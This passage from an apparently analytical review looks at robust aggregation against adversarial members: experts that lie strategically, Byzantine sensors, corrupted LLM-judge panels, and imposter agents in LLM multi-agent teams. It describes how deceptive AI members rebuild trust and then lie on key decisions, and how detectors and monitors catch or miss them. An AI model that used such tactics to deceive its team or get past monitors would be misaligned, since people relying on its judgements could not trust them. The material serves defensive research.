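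An adversary who can react to events does better. Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, analyse a member that lies while its weight is high and tells the truth once it has fallen. It regains weight whenever it is right and the honest member is wrong, and then lies again. With halving, equal starting weights and a μ of 0.7, this raises the long-run loss from 30% to at least 33.5%. They prove that no strategy can raise the loss above 1 − μ², or 51% here, for any fixed penalty. An adaptive version of the algorithm brings the loss back towards 30% in the long run.

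A machine that repeatedly rebuilds trust is therefore a limited threat to a group that makes many equally important decisions and learns the answer each time. A group can't safely assume either condition. A machine that is honest for thousands of decisions and lies about the one that matters adds only one mistake to the count, well within any of these limits. Musaffar and colleagues also point out that feedback in real tasks is often delayed or ambiguous. When it is delayed, as with cancers missed at screening, neither the players' way of updating nor a fixed penalty would lower the machine's weight until the group learned the answer.

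### Looking for the change in behaviour

Another defence is to look for signs of hostile intent instead of waiting for errors to accumulate. In *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs*, Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026) gave language models records from the same 25 teams and asked them whether the machine was being helpful or adversarial. The best models answered correctly about 82% of the time, whether they saw five rounds or ten. GPT-4o did no better than guessing on ten-round records.

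Models without extra training classified every single round as helpful. After training on 50 single rounds, GPT-4.1-mini detected every adversarial round but also wrongly flagged 18% of the others. Waiting for three suspicious rounds before accusing the machine gave an accuracy of about 78%, but let the attack continue in the meantime.

It is unclear what the models were detecting. The paper contradicts itself about whether the records included the correct answers. If they did, a model could have just counted the machine's errors. The records also showed how the players divided their influence, so a model may have picked up the players' growing distrust. Every honest round came before every adversarial one, so a model could also have used any other difference between early and late play.

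With an accuracy of 82%, the detector would also raise many false alarms if compromised machines were rare. If one machine in a hundred were compromised, and the detector erred equally often on honest and compromised machines, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct, so a group that excluded every machine it suspected would mostly lose honest members.

Nobody has yet tested the detector against an adversary that tries to evade it, or with a live team whose players could act on its warnings. No other research group appears to have repeated the trivia experiment either, so the evidence on how people reweight a machine's judgements once it starts lying still comes from these 25 teams.

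## Sensor networks in which some members send false reports

In the trivia game, players learned the right answer after every round. A sensor network usually gets no such feedback and has to judge its members by their reports alone. In the standard engineering model, a centre collects yes-or-no reports from members, an unknown share of which are compromised. The members might be radios that each judge whether a frequency is in use. The term "Byzantine" for compromised members comes from research on computer systems with faulty parts. According to *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019), the term in its general form covers members that collude, inject false data and distort the result in any way they like. Most sensor models let attackers do much less, and their results depend on these limits.

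### How false reports lower the weight of every report

The standard rule for combining reports is the Chair–Varshney rule of 1986, an engineering form of log-odds weighting. If all members are equally accurate and both kinds of error are equally common, it reduces to a majority vote. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines*, point out that using the rule against attackers requires knowing which members are compromised and how often they falsify their reports, which the centre rarely knows.

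A centre without that knowledge can still work out how reliable an average report is. Suppose every member judges correctly with probability p, a share a of the members is compromised, and a compromised member reverses its own judgement with probability f. An average report is then reversed with probability af. It is right if the judgement was right and the member did not reverse it, or if the judgement was wrong and the member did:

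probability that a report is right = p(1 − af) + (1 − p)af

With p = 0.9, a = 0.3 and f = 1, this is 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66, and the correct weight falls from 2.20 to 0.66. The table shows the effect on a majority vote of 20 members when compromised members always lie. The error rates for shares of 30% to 45% come from Abrardo and colleagues' simulations.

| Share compromised | Reports that are right | Correct weight | Majority wrong |
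|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.0004% |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 7.3% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 23.9% |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 36.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Lowering every weight by the same factor does not change the result of a majority vote. The discount matters only when the centre has other information to combine with the reports. If only one item in ten is a yes, a lead of two yes reports among 20 is enough for the centre to decide yes at the original weight, but at the lower weight it needs a lead of four. The discount also matters if the network includes a trusted person. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39, which is less than an honest sensor's but about twice that of a sensor with a 30% chance of being compromised.

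### The one-half limit

When af = 1/2, a report is right half the time however accurate the sensors are, so it carries no information. Attackers who always lie reach this point when they control half the members. Observing the network for longer does not help, because the two halves contradict each other on most questions, and the reports would look the same if every correct answer were reversed and the honest and lying halves were swapped.

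If attackers controlled more than half the members and all of them always lied, a centre that knew this could choose the opposite of what the majority reported. But the attackers can prevent this by having some of their members report honestly, so that exactly half the network lies.

The limit is one half under three assumptions:

- The members are equally accurate, and the centre has no prior reason to trust one more than another.
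- Compromised members do not know the right answer, so they can only reverse their own judgements.
- The centre has no evidence except the yes-or-no reports.

If a fraction a of the sensors are attackers that know the answer and always contradict it, and the rest are right with probability p, then a report is right with probability (1 − a)p. For a single decision, this falls to one half when a = 1 − 1/(2p), which is 44.4% for sensors that are right 90% of the time. The same formula gave the limit on how often drone operators could copy a machine that was always wrong.

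A far smaller share of compromised members can defeat detection if members report measurements instead of votes. *Consensus based Detection in the Presence of Data Falsification Attacks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and Varshney, 2015) studies networks without a centre, in which members repeatedly average their readings with their neighbours' until all hold the same value. Each member sets its own weight in that average, so an attacker can claim a large one. Even with equal weights, an attacker can change its reading by any amount. If a real signal raises readings by S on average, and compromised members shift theirs by D in the wrong direction, the network's average is the same with and without a signal once the compromised share reaches S/(2D). If D is ten times S, that share is 5%. A yes-or-no vote limits how much harm one report can do, and rules such as trimmed means set a similar limit for measurements.

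The limit can also be higher if the centre has other evidence about its members. *Exploiting trust for resilient hypothesis testing* (Gil, 2024) describes robots that observe one another's trustworthiness separately from the question they are voting on. With these observations, the centre can reach a sound decision from a single noisy measurement per robot, even if malicious robots outnumber legitimate ones.

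### A game between the attackers and the centre

A centre can learn more about its members by deciding several questions together. Abrardo and colleagues simulated 20 members, each with 90% accurate judgements, who reported on either four or ten yes-or-no questions. Their rule calculates how probable the reports would be under each possible sequence of true answers (16 sequences for four questions, 1,024 for ten), then selects the sequence that makes the reports most probable.

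This rule uses the reports of consistent liars as evidence. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of being compromised and compromised members always lie. For a given sequence of four answers, a member that matches all four contributes a factor of 0.459, one that matches two contributes 0.008, and one that matches none contributes 0.197. A member that contradicts every answer supports the sequence much more than one that agrees half the time, because if the sequence is true, the member that contradicts every answer is almost certainly a liar.

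If a member's judgement is 90% accurate but it always reports the opposite, its reports are right 10% of the time. Once the centre has identified this member, the correct weight for it is −2.20, which reverses its reports and makes them as useful as an honest member's. If the member instead reverses half its judgements, its reports are right 50% of the time and its correct weight is zero, because they give the centre no information. An attacker who expects the centre to identify the members it controls may therefore do better by having them reverse half their judgements than all of them.

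To use the rule, the centre needs to know f, the rate at which compromised members lie. Abrardo and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which the attackers choose f and the centre chooses a guess of f to use in its rule, without either seeing the other's choice. The payoff is the centre's error rate, which the attackers try to raise and the centre tries to lower. At an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its choice alone, though one or both may have to choose at random between several values. The researchers tried values from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, with 50,000 simulated trials for each value of f.

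The table compares the game's rule with a majority vote and with exclusion by reputation, in which the centre ignores members whose reports make them look suspicious. The attackers always lie under the last two rules, which is their best choice there.

| What the centre knows | Questions | Attackers' choice in the game | Majority wrong | Exclusion wrong | Game's rule wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
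| Each member has a 30% chance of being compromised | 4 | Always lie | 7.3% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| | 10 | Always lie | 7.3% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Exactly 6 of 20 are compromised | 4 | Lie half the time | 1.7% | 0.2% | 0.038% |
| | 10 | Lie half the time | 1.6% | 0.015% | 0.012% |
| Exactly 9 of 20 are compromised | 4 | Always lie | 27.9% | 18.6% | 5.5% |
| | 10 | Either, with equal chances | 27.9% | 7.0% | 0.16% |
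| Fewer than half are compromised | 4 | Always lie | 15.4% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| | 10 | Always lie (60%) or half the time (40%) | 15.4% | 2.7% | 0.068% |

Longer sequences make compromised members easier to identify, so the attackers move towards sending false reports half the time. The centre can make more errors if it misjudges their behaviour. If nine members are compromised and the centre assumes that they always send false reports, but they do so only half the time, its error rate on ten questions rises from 0.16% to 1.7%.

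In the first two rows, almost all the remaining errors come from networks in which attackers make up at least half the members. If each of 20 members has a 30% chance of being an attacker, attackers make up more than half the members in 1.7% of networks and exactly half in 3.1%. If always lying makes the centre wrong in every network of the first kind and in half of the second, the centre is wrong 3.3% of the time, the same rate as the game's rule with ten questions. When the chance is 45%, the same calculation gives 33%, and the simulated rate is 33.1%. A better rule could therefore hardly improve these results. Assurance that attackers are a minority does help, and a network might get it by controlling who can join.

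The attackers in the game lie at the same rate on every question, so they cannot behave honestly until an important question arrives and then lie. They also lie independently of one another. Kallas (2024), in *Deep Learning for Resilient Adversarial Decision Fusion in Byzantine Networks*, describes later work on synchronised attacks, in which compromised members agree on a false sequence of answers and report as honest members would if it were true. Because their errors coincide, they look like a second honest group. Kallas also reports that a neural network made no errors in the 45% case. No rule could achieve that against attackers who always lie, so the test must have posed an easier problem than the game.

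### Reputation as an estimate of who is compromised

In the game, the centre's rule averages over all the possibilities for which members are compromised, so the centre never has to decide who they are. Reputation schemes make that judgement by comparing each member's reports with the group's decisions or with the other members' reports. They then ignore members with a low reputation or give them less weight. This takes far less computation than checking every sequence, but it has two drawbacks.

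Excluding suspected members discards useful evidence. When nine of the 20 members are compromised, ignoring them gives an error rate of 7.0% on ten questions, compared with 0.16% for the game's rule. Kailkhura and colleagues make the same objection for networks without a centre, and propose learning each member's weight from the statistics of its data. They describe an existing scheme that drops the most extreme value in every round. It can handle only one attacker, and if there is none, it drops an honest member's value.

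The second drawback is that the decisions used to judge reputation may be wrong, as in the running example, where the compromised machine looked like the most reliable member. Abrardo and colleagues mention a scheme that avoids this by comparing each member's behaviour with the behaviour expected of an honest member. It works even when most members are compromised, but needs a very long series of reports.

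### Guarantees against every attack

The game's error rates hold only for attackers who behave as the model assumes. Muller, Wang and Sun (2020), in *Provably Robust Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Sources of Information*, instead look for the probability of a correct decision that a rule can guarantee whatever the attackers report. Wang, Muller and Sun (2024), in *Provably Secure Decisions based on Potentially Malicious Information*, extend the analysis. In their model, attackers know the right answer and the decision rule, and coordinate their reports. But they also assume that honest sources are always right and that the group knows each source's probability of being honest.

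If the sources split into two camps with different answers, either camp might be the honest one, and no rule can be right in both cases. The group therefore does best to side with the camp more likely to be honest. If the sources' chances of being honest are independent and all above one half, this is the same as a weighted vote with log-odds weights, except that p is now the probability that a source is honest rather than correct. An attacker can change how often its source is right, but not whether the source was compromised.

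If three sources are honest with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, their weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The first source outweighs the other two combined, so it alone determines the decision, which is guaranteed to be correct 80% of the time. Equal votes guarantee a correct decision only when at least two sources are honest, which happens 78.8% of the time.

Wang and colleagues ignore any source that is more likely to be compromised than honest. In another of their examples, three sources have 65%, 60% and 42% probabilities of being honest. If the group ignores the third source, it follows the first and is guaranteed to be correct at least 65% of the time. Log-odds weights would give the third source a negative weight, −0.32. When the other two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the group would then choose the opposite of the third source's report, so a true report from that source would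 lead to a wrong decision. The group could be sure of a correct decision only if the first two sources were both honest, which happens 39% of the time.

If 20 sources each have a 30% chance of being compromised, honest sources never err and a coin toss settles ties, a majority vote is right at least 96.7% of the time, even in the worst case. Real sensors make mistakes, which Wang and colleagues suggest counting as malice. With 90% accurate sensors, the probability of honesty then falls from 70% to 63%, and the guarantee falls to 87.9%. In the earlier simulations, where attackers did not know the answer, the same vote was right 92.7% of the time (first table).

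The calculation becomes harder if members are likely to be compromised together, as when one attacker runs many accounts. Suppose three machines each have a 70% chance of being honest. If those chances are independent, a majority vote will be right at least 78.4% of the time. If two of the machines run the same software and are always compromised together, that minimum falls to 70%, even though each machine is still 70% likely to be honest. Wang and colleagues prove that finding the best rule for an arbitrary pattern of dependence is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every large case quickly.

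The guarantee also depends on knowing the probabilities of honesty, and how a group should learn them is left to future work. A source could answer truthfully to raise its estimated honesty before it lies, as the trivia machine did, and the guarantee may not hold if the estimates are wrong.

### People who use the sensors as references

None of these models includes people. Quan, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Human-machine Hierarchical Networks for Decision Making under Byzantine Attacks*, put people between the sensors and the centre. Each simulated person makes their own observations and also receives reports from a small set of sensors. Over ten time steps, during which the right answer stays the same, each person does the following:

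1. The person starts with the same odds of honesty for every sensor, based on the estimated share of compromised ones.
2. At each step, the person makes a fresh observation and reads the sensors' reports.
3. The person raises the odds that a sensor is honest if its report fits what they currently believe about the answer, and lowers them if it does not.
4. The person combines their own judgement with the reports, giving each sensor a weight that depends on its odds of honesty.

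The centre then takes a majority vote of the people, excluding the sensors. It also keeps a reputation for each sensor, which rises or falls according to how many of the people connected to that sensor believe it is honest. A sensor whose reputation falls far enough is labelled compromised.

With the study's settings, an honest sensor is right about 92% of the time. Suppose a person is 80% sure that the answer is yes and gives even odds that a particular sensor is honest. The sensor then reports yes. An honest sensor would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.92 + 0.2 × 0.08, or 75.2%, and one that always lies would do so with probability 24.8%. The odds that the sensor is honest therefore rise from 1 to about 3. Its effective accuracy is now about 71%, so its next report has a weight of about 0.90 instead of zero. If the person had no opinion about the answer, both probabilities would be 50% and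 the report would not change the odds that the sensor is honest. The network can get past the one-half limit because the person has evidence of their own.

Quan and colleagues simulated 20 people and 60 sensors. The table gives errors per million decisions.

| Rule | 10% of sensors compromised | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people and sensors | 70 | 70,000 | 996,000 |
| Majority of people alone | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
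| Chair–Varshney rule, share known | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| People using sensors as references, share known | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Chair–Varshney rule, share assumed to be 50% | 800 | 1,300 | 1,800 |
| People using sensors as references, share assumed to be 50% | 17 | 0.41 | 33 |

If the share of compromised sensors is known at the centre, the hierarchy is no better than the Chair–Varshney rule. It does better when the share is unknown, because people can start by assuming 50% and correct that estimate as reports arrive.

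The results when 90% of sensors are compromised depend on how the attackers behave. In the simulations, the 54 compromised sensors reverse every judgement, so a person who recognises them can flip their reports and use them as reliable evidence. If these sensors reversed half of their judgements instead, only the six honest sensors would be informative. Abrardo and colleagues had already shown that attackers may prefer this strategy when the centre can identify them, but Quan and colleagues did not test it.

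The comparison with people alone may also be unfair, because those people seem to have had one observation each instead of ten. Under the study's settings, a simulated person is right about 79% of the time from one observation, and a single vote of 20 such people would be wrong roughly 2,100 times in a million, which is close to the reported 2,500. Estimating the rates below one in a million would take many millions of simulated decisions, and the paper does not state how many it used.

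Quan and colleagues also consider people who have a private clue about the answer. They model two ways of combining the clue with the person's own observation, which match the "either" and "both" rules in breast screening. These rules can be less accurate than a good clue alone. If the clue is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item, the "either" rule reduces the person's error rate from about 21% to 15%, but following the clue alone would reduce it to 10%.

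No human subjects took part. The simulated people are all honest, update their beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and know how accurate the sensors are. In *Experiments and Models for Decision Fusion by Humans in Inference Networks*, Vempaty, Varshney and colleagues found in behavioural experiments that real people combine others' decisions with an element of chance, whereas a machine would always combine the same reports in the same way. In *Human-Machine Inference Networks for Smart Decision Making*, Vempaty, Kailkhura and Varshney (2018) therefore recommend modelling how people actually decide before designing rules for mixed networks.

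A person whose first impression is wrong would also update in the wrong direction. Someone who is 80% sure of the wrong answer would cut an honest sensor's odds by a factor of three each time it reported the truth, and would come to trust the liars. If something misled all 20 people at once, their votes would all be wrong and the centre would lower the honest sensors' reputations. The hierarchy could also fail if people copied the sensors' reports before testing them against their own evidence, because they would pass the attackers' lies on to the centre as human votes. The drone operators seem to have copied their machine about half the time.

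## Panels of language-model judges with corrupted members

Developers often need ratings for thousands of language-model answers, too many for people to read, so they have other language models score them. A panel of such judges combines several models' scores, usually by taking the mean. Verga and colleagues proposed such panels in 2024, using small models from different families. According to *Who judges the judges?* (2026), their panel agreed with human ratings better than one large judge did, at a seventh of the cost.

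As with sensors that report measurements, the harm depends on both the number and the size of the false scores. In several recent studies, researchers deliberately corrupted members of these panels, so the panels are a good test of robust aggregation.

### Discarding the extreme scores

Suppose seven judges score an answer from 0 to 1. Five honest judges give 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.85, and an adversary makes the other two give 0. The mean is 0.56, compared with 0.78 for the honest judges alone. A truncated mean discards equal numbers of the lowest and highest scores and averages the rest. Discarding two of each gives 0.75. The median, which keeps only the middle score, is also 0.75.

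If the two compromised judges give 1 instead of 0, the truncated mean rises to 0.82. The adversary can therefore move it only between 0.75 and 0.82, compared with 0.56 to 0.84 for the plain mean. As long as the panel discards at least as many scores at each end as it has compromised judges, the result stays within the range of the honest scores. However, an adversary could still decide whether this answer reached a pass mark of 0.80.

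In each further row of the table, one more honest judge switches to 0.

| Compromised judges | Scores | Mean | Truncated mean (two discarded at each end) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 7 | 0, 0, 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 of 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0.70, 0.80, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 4 of 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0 |

With four compromised judges, the truncated mean is worse than the plain mean, because it discards two of the three honest scores but only two of the four false ones. The median fails completely. Discarding a different number of scores would not help, because more than half of the judges are compromised, and the one-half limit for sensor networks applies here too.

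### When truncation is the best rule

In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, no rule can do better than a truncated mean. In their model, n experts each report yes or no, and k of them are adversaries who know the right answer, see the honest reports and coordinate their own. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their errors may be related in any way, and the group does not know how.

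Guo and Kong compare rules by their regret, which is a rule's expected error minus that of an ideal rule that is given only the honest reports and the relation between the experts' errors. Worst-case error alone would not be a useful comparison, because every rule does badly when the experts have no information. The best rule has the lowest worst-case regret across all possible relations between the experts' errors and all possible actions by the adversaries.

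If x of the n experts say yes, the truncated mean discards k reports at each end and gives yes a probability of

(x − k) / (n − 2k)

or 0 if x is at most k, and 1 if x is at least n − k. This rule is optimal if error means the distance between the stated probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), and if the share of adversaries, γ = k/n, is below a limit. The limit depends on the experts' accuracy and on how likely a yes is beforehand. If yes and no are equally likely and honest experts are right with probability p on both, the limit is 1 − 1/(2p), the same as for sensor attackers who know the answer. The worst-case regret is then

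(1 − γ)(1 − p) / (1 − 2γ)

For experts who are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%.

| Share of adversaries | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 |

A rule with a regret of 0.50 does no better than a coin toss. Above the limit, the best rule ignores the reports and always gives the same answer.

The regret depends on the share of adversaries, not their number, so 2 adversaries among 10 experts do as much harm as 20 among 100. Unlike in Condorcet's theorem, a larger group has no advantage here, because the honest experts may all make the same mistakes and the extra ones may add nothing new. A panel whose errors are partly independent would do better than the table suggests.

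The group also has to know k. With ten experts who are 80% accurate and two adversaries, discarding the two highest and two lowest reports gives a regret of 0.27. Discarding one or three at each end gives about 0.32, and the plain mean gives 0.36. These figures follow from the paper's definitions. Guo and Kong's printed formula for a misjudged k gives the plain mean a negative regret, so it appears to have a sign reversed.

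Truncation may matter less when most members are accurate. One test added adversaries that always opposed the majority to a group of 100 image classifiers. A randomised version of the truncated mean and an ordinary majority vote were both right about 96% of the time. The theorem covers only yes-or-no reports from equally accurate experts. In a more general model, Guo and Kong find that even a small group of adversaries can do serious damage.

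### A small robust panel against one large judge

*RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) tested panels of three judges drawn from 13 openly available language models with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters. The reference scores in its three benchmarks came from people or GPT-4.

Judges rate most answers on four or five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each judge's report is a list of numbers, or a point in space. Acharya and colleagues replace the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points. Software finds it as follows:

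1. Start with the mean of the judges' points.
2. Give each judge a weight of one divided by its distance from the current estimate.
3. Recalculate the weighted mean, and repeat until it stops moving.

The method lowers a judge's weight on an item when that judge's scores are far from the others', and it doesn't require a record of past accuracy. It can also detect an odd combination of scores, even when each score is within the permitted range. For example, if the other judges give about 2.5 for each of two qualities, scores of 0 and 5 are far from theirs.

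Acharya and colleagues replaced up to 50% of the judges' reports with false ones. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) on a benchmark scored from 0 to 4, when 30% of the reports were random extreme scores.

| Judge or panel | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-3 alone | 675 billion | 1.55 |
| Three small judges, mean | 38 billion | about 1.45 |
| Three small judges, geometric median | 38 billion | 1.18 |

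Most of the improvement comes from the combining rule, since the same three judges with a plain mean were only slightly better than the large model. The large model had the same share of its reports corrupted but no other judges' reports to offset them, so the comparison does not show that small models are better judges. The panel is also only partly protected, because with 30% corruption at least two of the three reports are false on 21.6% of items.

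The geometric median's advantage over the mean was smaller for other kinds of corruption. When the false reports were all zeros or mirror images of the correct scores, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 for one of the larger panels. Without corruption, the geometric median increased the error, usually by about 1% but by up to 6.4%.

The paper's most dramatic result is of limited use because it depends on an attack that rejecting scores outside the 0-to-4 scale would have prevented. When false scores could be arbitrarily large, the mean had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median 9.2, which makes both useless on that scale. If the panel enforces the scale, one corrupted judge in three can move the mean by at most 1.33.

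Acharya and colleagues also prove a limit on the geometric median's error. For a panel of three, the guaranteed probability that the limit holds is at most 31% if the judges' errors are independent, and the proof gives no guarantee with the correlations they measured between judges.

Judges can also fail without an adversary. When software cannot read a judge's output, it records a zero for every quality. This happened to 0.6% of reports on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest model was 33%.

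### Judges that fail together

A median removes unusual scores, so it does not help if most of the panel makes the same mistake. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, describes judges that approved almost every answer, including wrong ones. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* reports that a majority vote of 14 judges reduced the worst-case error only from 17.6% to 14.8%. Rejecting an answer when at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8%. A regression that corrected for the judges' bias reduced it to 1.2%, but required about 200 hours of human labelling.

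The four-judge veto is a version of the "either" rule from breast screening and has similar weaknesses. An adversary who controls four of the 14 judges can reject any answer. To get a bad answer approved, the adversary must suppress objections until fewer than four remain, which is easy if few honest judges would object.

Using models from different developers reduces shared errors but does not remove them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent votes, and the best single judge was at least as accurate as the whole panel. Better rules for combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent votes would have achieved.

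Judges that are copies of one model have the same parameters, so altered text that misleads one copy may mislead all of them, and an adversary who tampers with the model corrupts every copy at once. Suppose a panel has seven judges, each with a 10% chance of being compromised. If these chances are independent, the adversary controls a majority 0.27% of the time. If four of the seven are copies that are always compromised together, the adversary controls a majority 10% of the time. The expected share of honest judges is 90% in both panels, but the second is about 37 times as likely to lose its honest majority.

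Counting each copy of a model as a separate panel member overstates the protection that a median provides. The people running the panel can reduce this problem by combining the copies' scores into one before taking the median across the different models. They can treat different products built on one underlying model the same way, if they know about the connection.

Copies may also be more persuasive to each other. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made the final decision after reading five others' answers and reasons. Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed when three of the five were adversaries. In several tasks, a larger Qwen model misled a smaller one more than GPT-4o did. Combining the judges' scores by formula avoids this influence,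 as long as the judges do not read each other's reasons first.

### The cost of looking for an imposter

A group can try to identify and exclude compromised members instead of limiting every member's influence. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, studied this with four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro that played chess as a team. On each turn, a chess engine proposed four moves of different quality, and the agents analysed them, discussed them and voted. The score is the engine's assessment of the final position in hundredths of a pawn, so +100 is an advantage of one pawn.

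| Condition | Median final score |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0 |
| Four agents | +198 |
| Four agents, warned of a possible imposter, none present | +46.5 |
| Imposter present, no warning | −284.5 |
| Imposter present, agents warned | +145 |
| Imposter present, detector reports its suspicions to the agents | +30.5 |
| Imposter present, detector silently removes suspects | +262 |

The warning alone removed most of the benefit of working as a team. Honest agents accused each other, and some concluded that they must be the imposter themselves. They also produced 57% more reasoning text. But when there was an imposter, warned agents did much better than unwarned ones.

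Whether to warn the agents therefore depends on how likely an imposter is. If we treat the medians as typical results, the warning loses about 150 points when there is no imposter and gains about 430 when there is one, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an imposter is above about 26%. The gain was only 188 points against an earlier, weaker imposter, and this smaller gain raises the break-even chance to about 45%.

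These estimates are rough because each condition had only 20 games, so each median is the average of the two middle games. The warned agents chose the best of the four moves almost as often as the unwarned ones (66.9% versus 69.1%). The difference between the two conditions is statistically significant, but the test combined four measures, including the amount of reasoning before the vote. The warning clearly increased that amount, so the test does not show that the agents played worse. The experiment also used only one model and one task.

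The detector was a small language model that read the discussion without taking part. When it correctly reported to the agents that there was no imposter, some took this as evidence that their teammates were competent. Agents who had favoured the best move against the majority then gave it up 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report.

Silent removal worked better, although the detector flagged only 34% of the imposter's turns. One flag excluded an agent for the rest of the game, and the detector removed the imposter in 89% of games and an honest agent only once. But the same agent was the imposter throughout each of these games, while in the other conditions the role passed randomly between agents. Permanent removal would be much less effective against an adversary who could take over a different member each turn. Le Mercier and colleagues also found that Gemini missed 61% of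 imposters when asked to identify them from the discussions, so a group should not assume that its own members can replace the detector.

### Excluding suspects before the vote

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, tested a defence for groups of five agents, two of them malicious. The agents discussed each question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. A separate language model checked every sentence for errors and gave each agent a suspicion score based on how many errors it found and how confident it was in them. If an agent's score exceeded a threshold, the defence corrected its errors and excluded it from the final vote.

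The averages below cover three models, three sets of questions and two kinds of attack.

| Defence | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 33.0% |
| Exclusion from the vote only | 45.0% |
| Correction of errors only | 63.8% |
| Both | 69.8% |

Exclusion helped, but correcting false statements before other agents relied on them helped more. Honest agents were always in the majority, so the low score without a defence suggests that the discussion often changed their answers. If the two malicious agents persuade one honest agent, the wrong answer wins by three votes to two. Excluding one malicious agent then produces a tie, and excluding both lets the right answer win by two to one. If the malicious agents persuade two honest agents, the wrong answer still wins by two to one after both malicious agents are excluded.

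The checker identified more than 70% of malicious agents for every model and set of questions. That figure does not count honest agents that the checker wrongly excluded, and each of these errors removes a useful vote. Some of the improvement may come from the checker's own knowledge, since a model that can correct a false statement may also know the answer. The defence roughly doubled the text the models processed.

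### Panels that include people

None of these experiments included people on the panel. They used human ratings only as a standard for judging the machines, so any conclusions about mixed panels are inferences.

Truncation could discard the human scores when they are most needed. Suppose five machines read the same altered document and each score an answer 0.20, while two people who judge it correctly give 0.80 and 0.85. Discarding two scores at each end removes both people's scores, and the result is 0.20. The plain mean would be 0.38. If the panel first combines the five mach, scores into one, the median of 0.20, 0.80 and 0.85 is 0.80. However, this would also let two bribed people overrule five honest machines. The panel's designers therefore have to decide which members are likely to fail together before they can choose a rule.

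A panel whose members differ in accuracy could use a weighted median, the score at which half the total weight lies on each side. The weighted median withstands arbitrary reports from members who together hold less than half the weight. In the running example, the 85% accurate machine has a log-odds weight of 1.73 out of a total of 4.27, or 41%, so a false score from it could not move the result outside the range of the people's scores. At 95% accuracy, the machine would have 54% of the weight, and the weighted median would always be the machine's score unless the panel capped that weight below half.

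The chess result does not show how people would respond to a warning. They might become more careful, or they might reject good advice, as the radiologists did when they dismissed cancers that a machine had correctly marked. A group could avoid this uncertainty by collecting people's judgements first and then removing a suspect machine from the calculation without announcing it. Silently removing a person would be harder to justify, especially if the detector might misclassify an unusual but correct opinion as sabotage. To test these possibilities, researchers would need to compare warnings, truncation and silent removal in panels of people and machines, with and without a compromised member.
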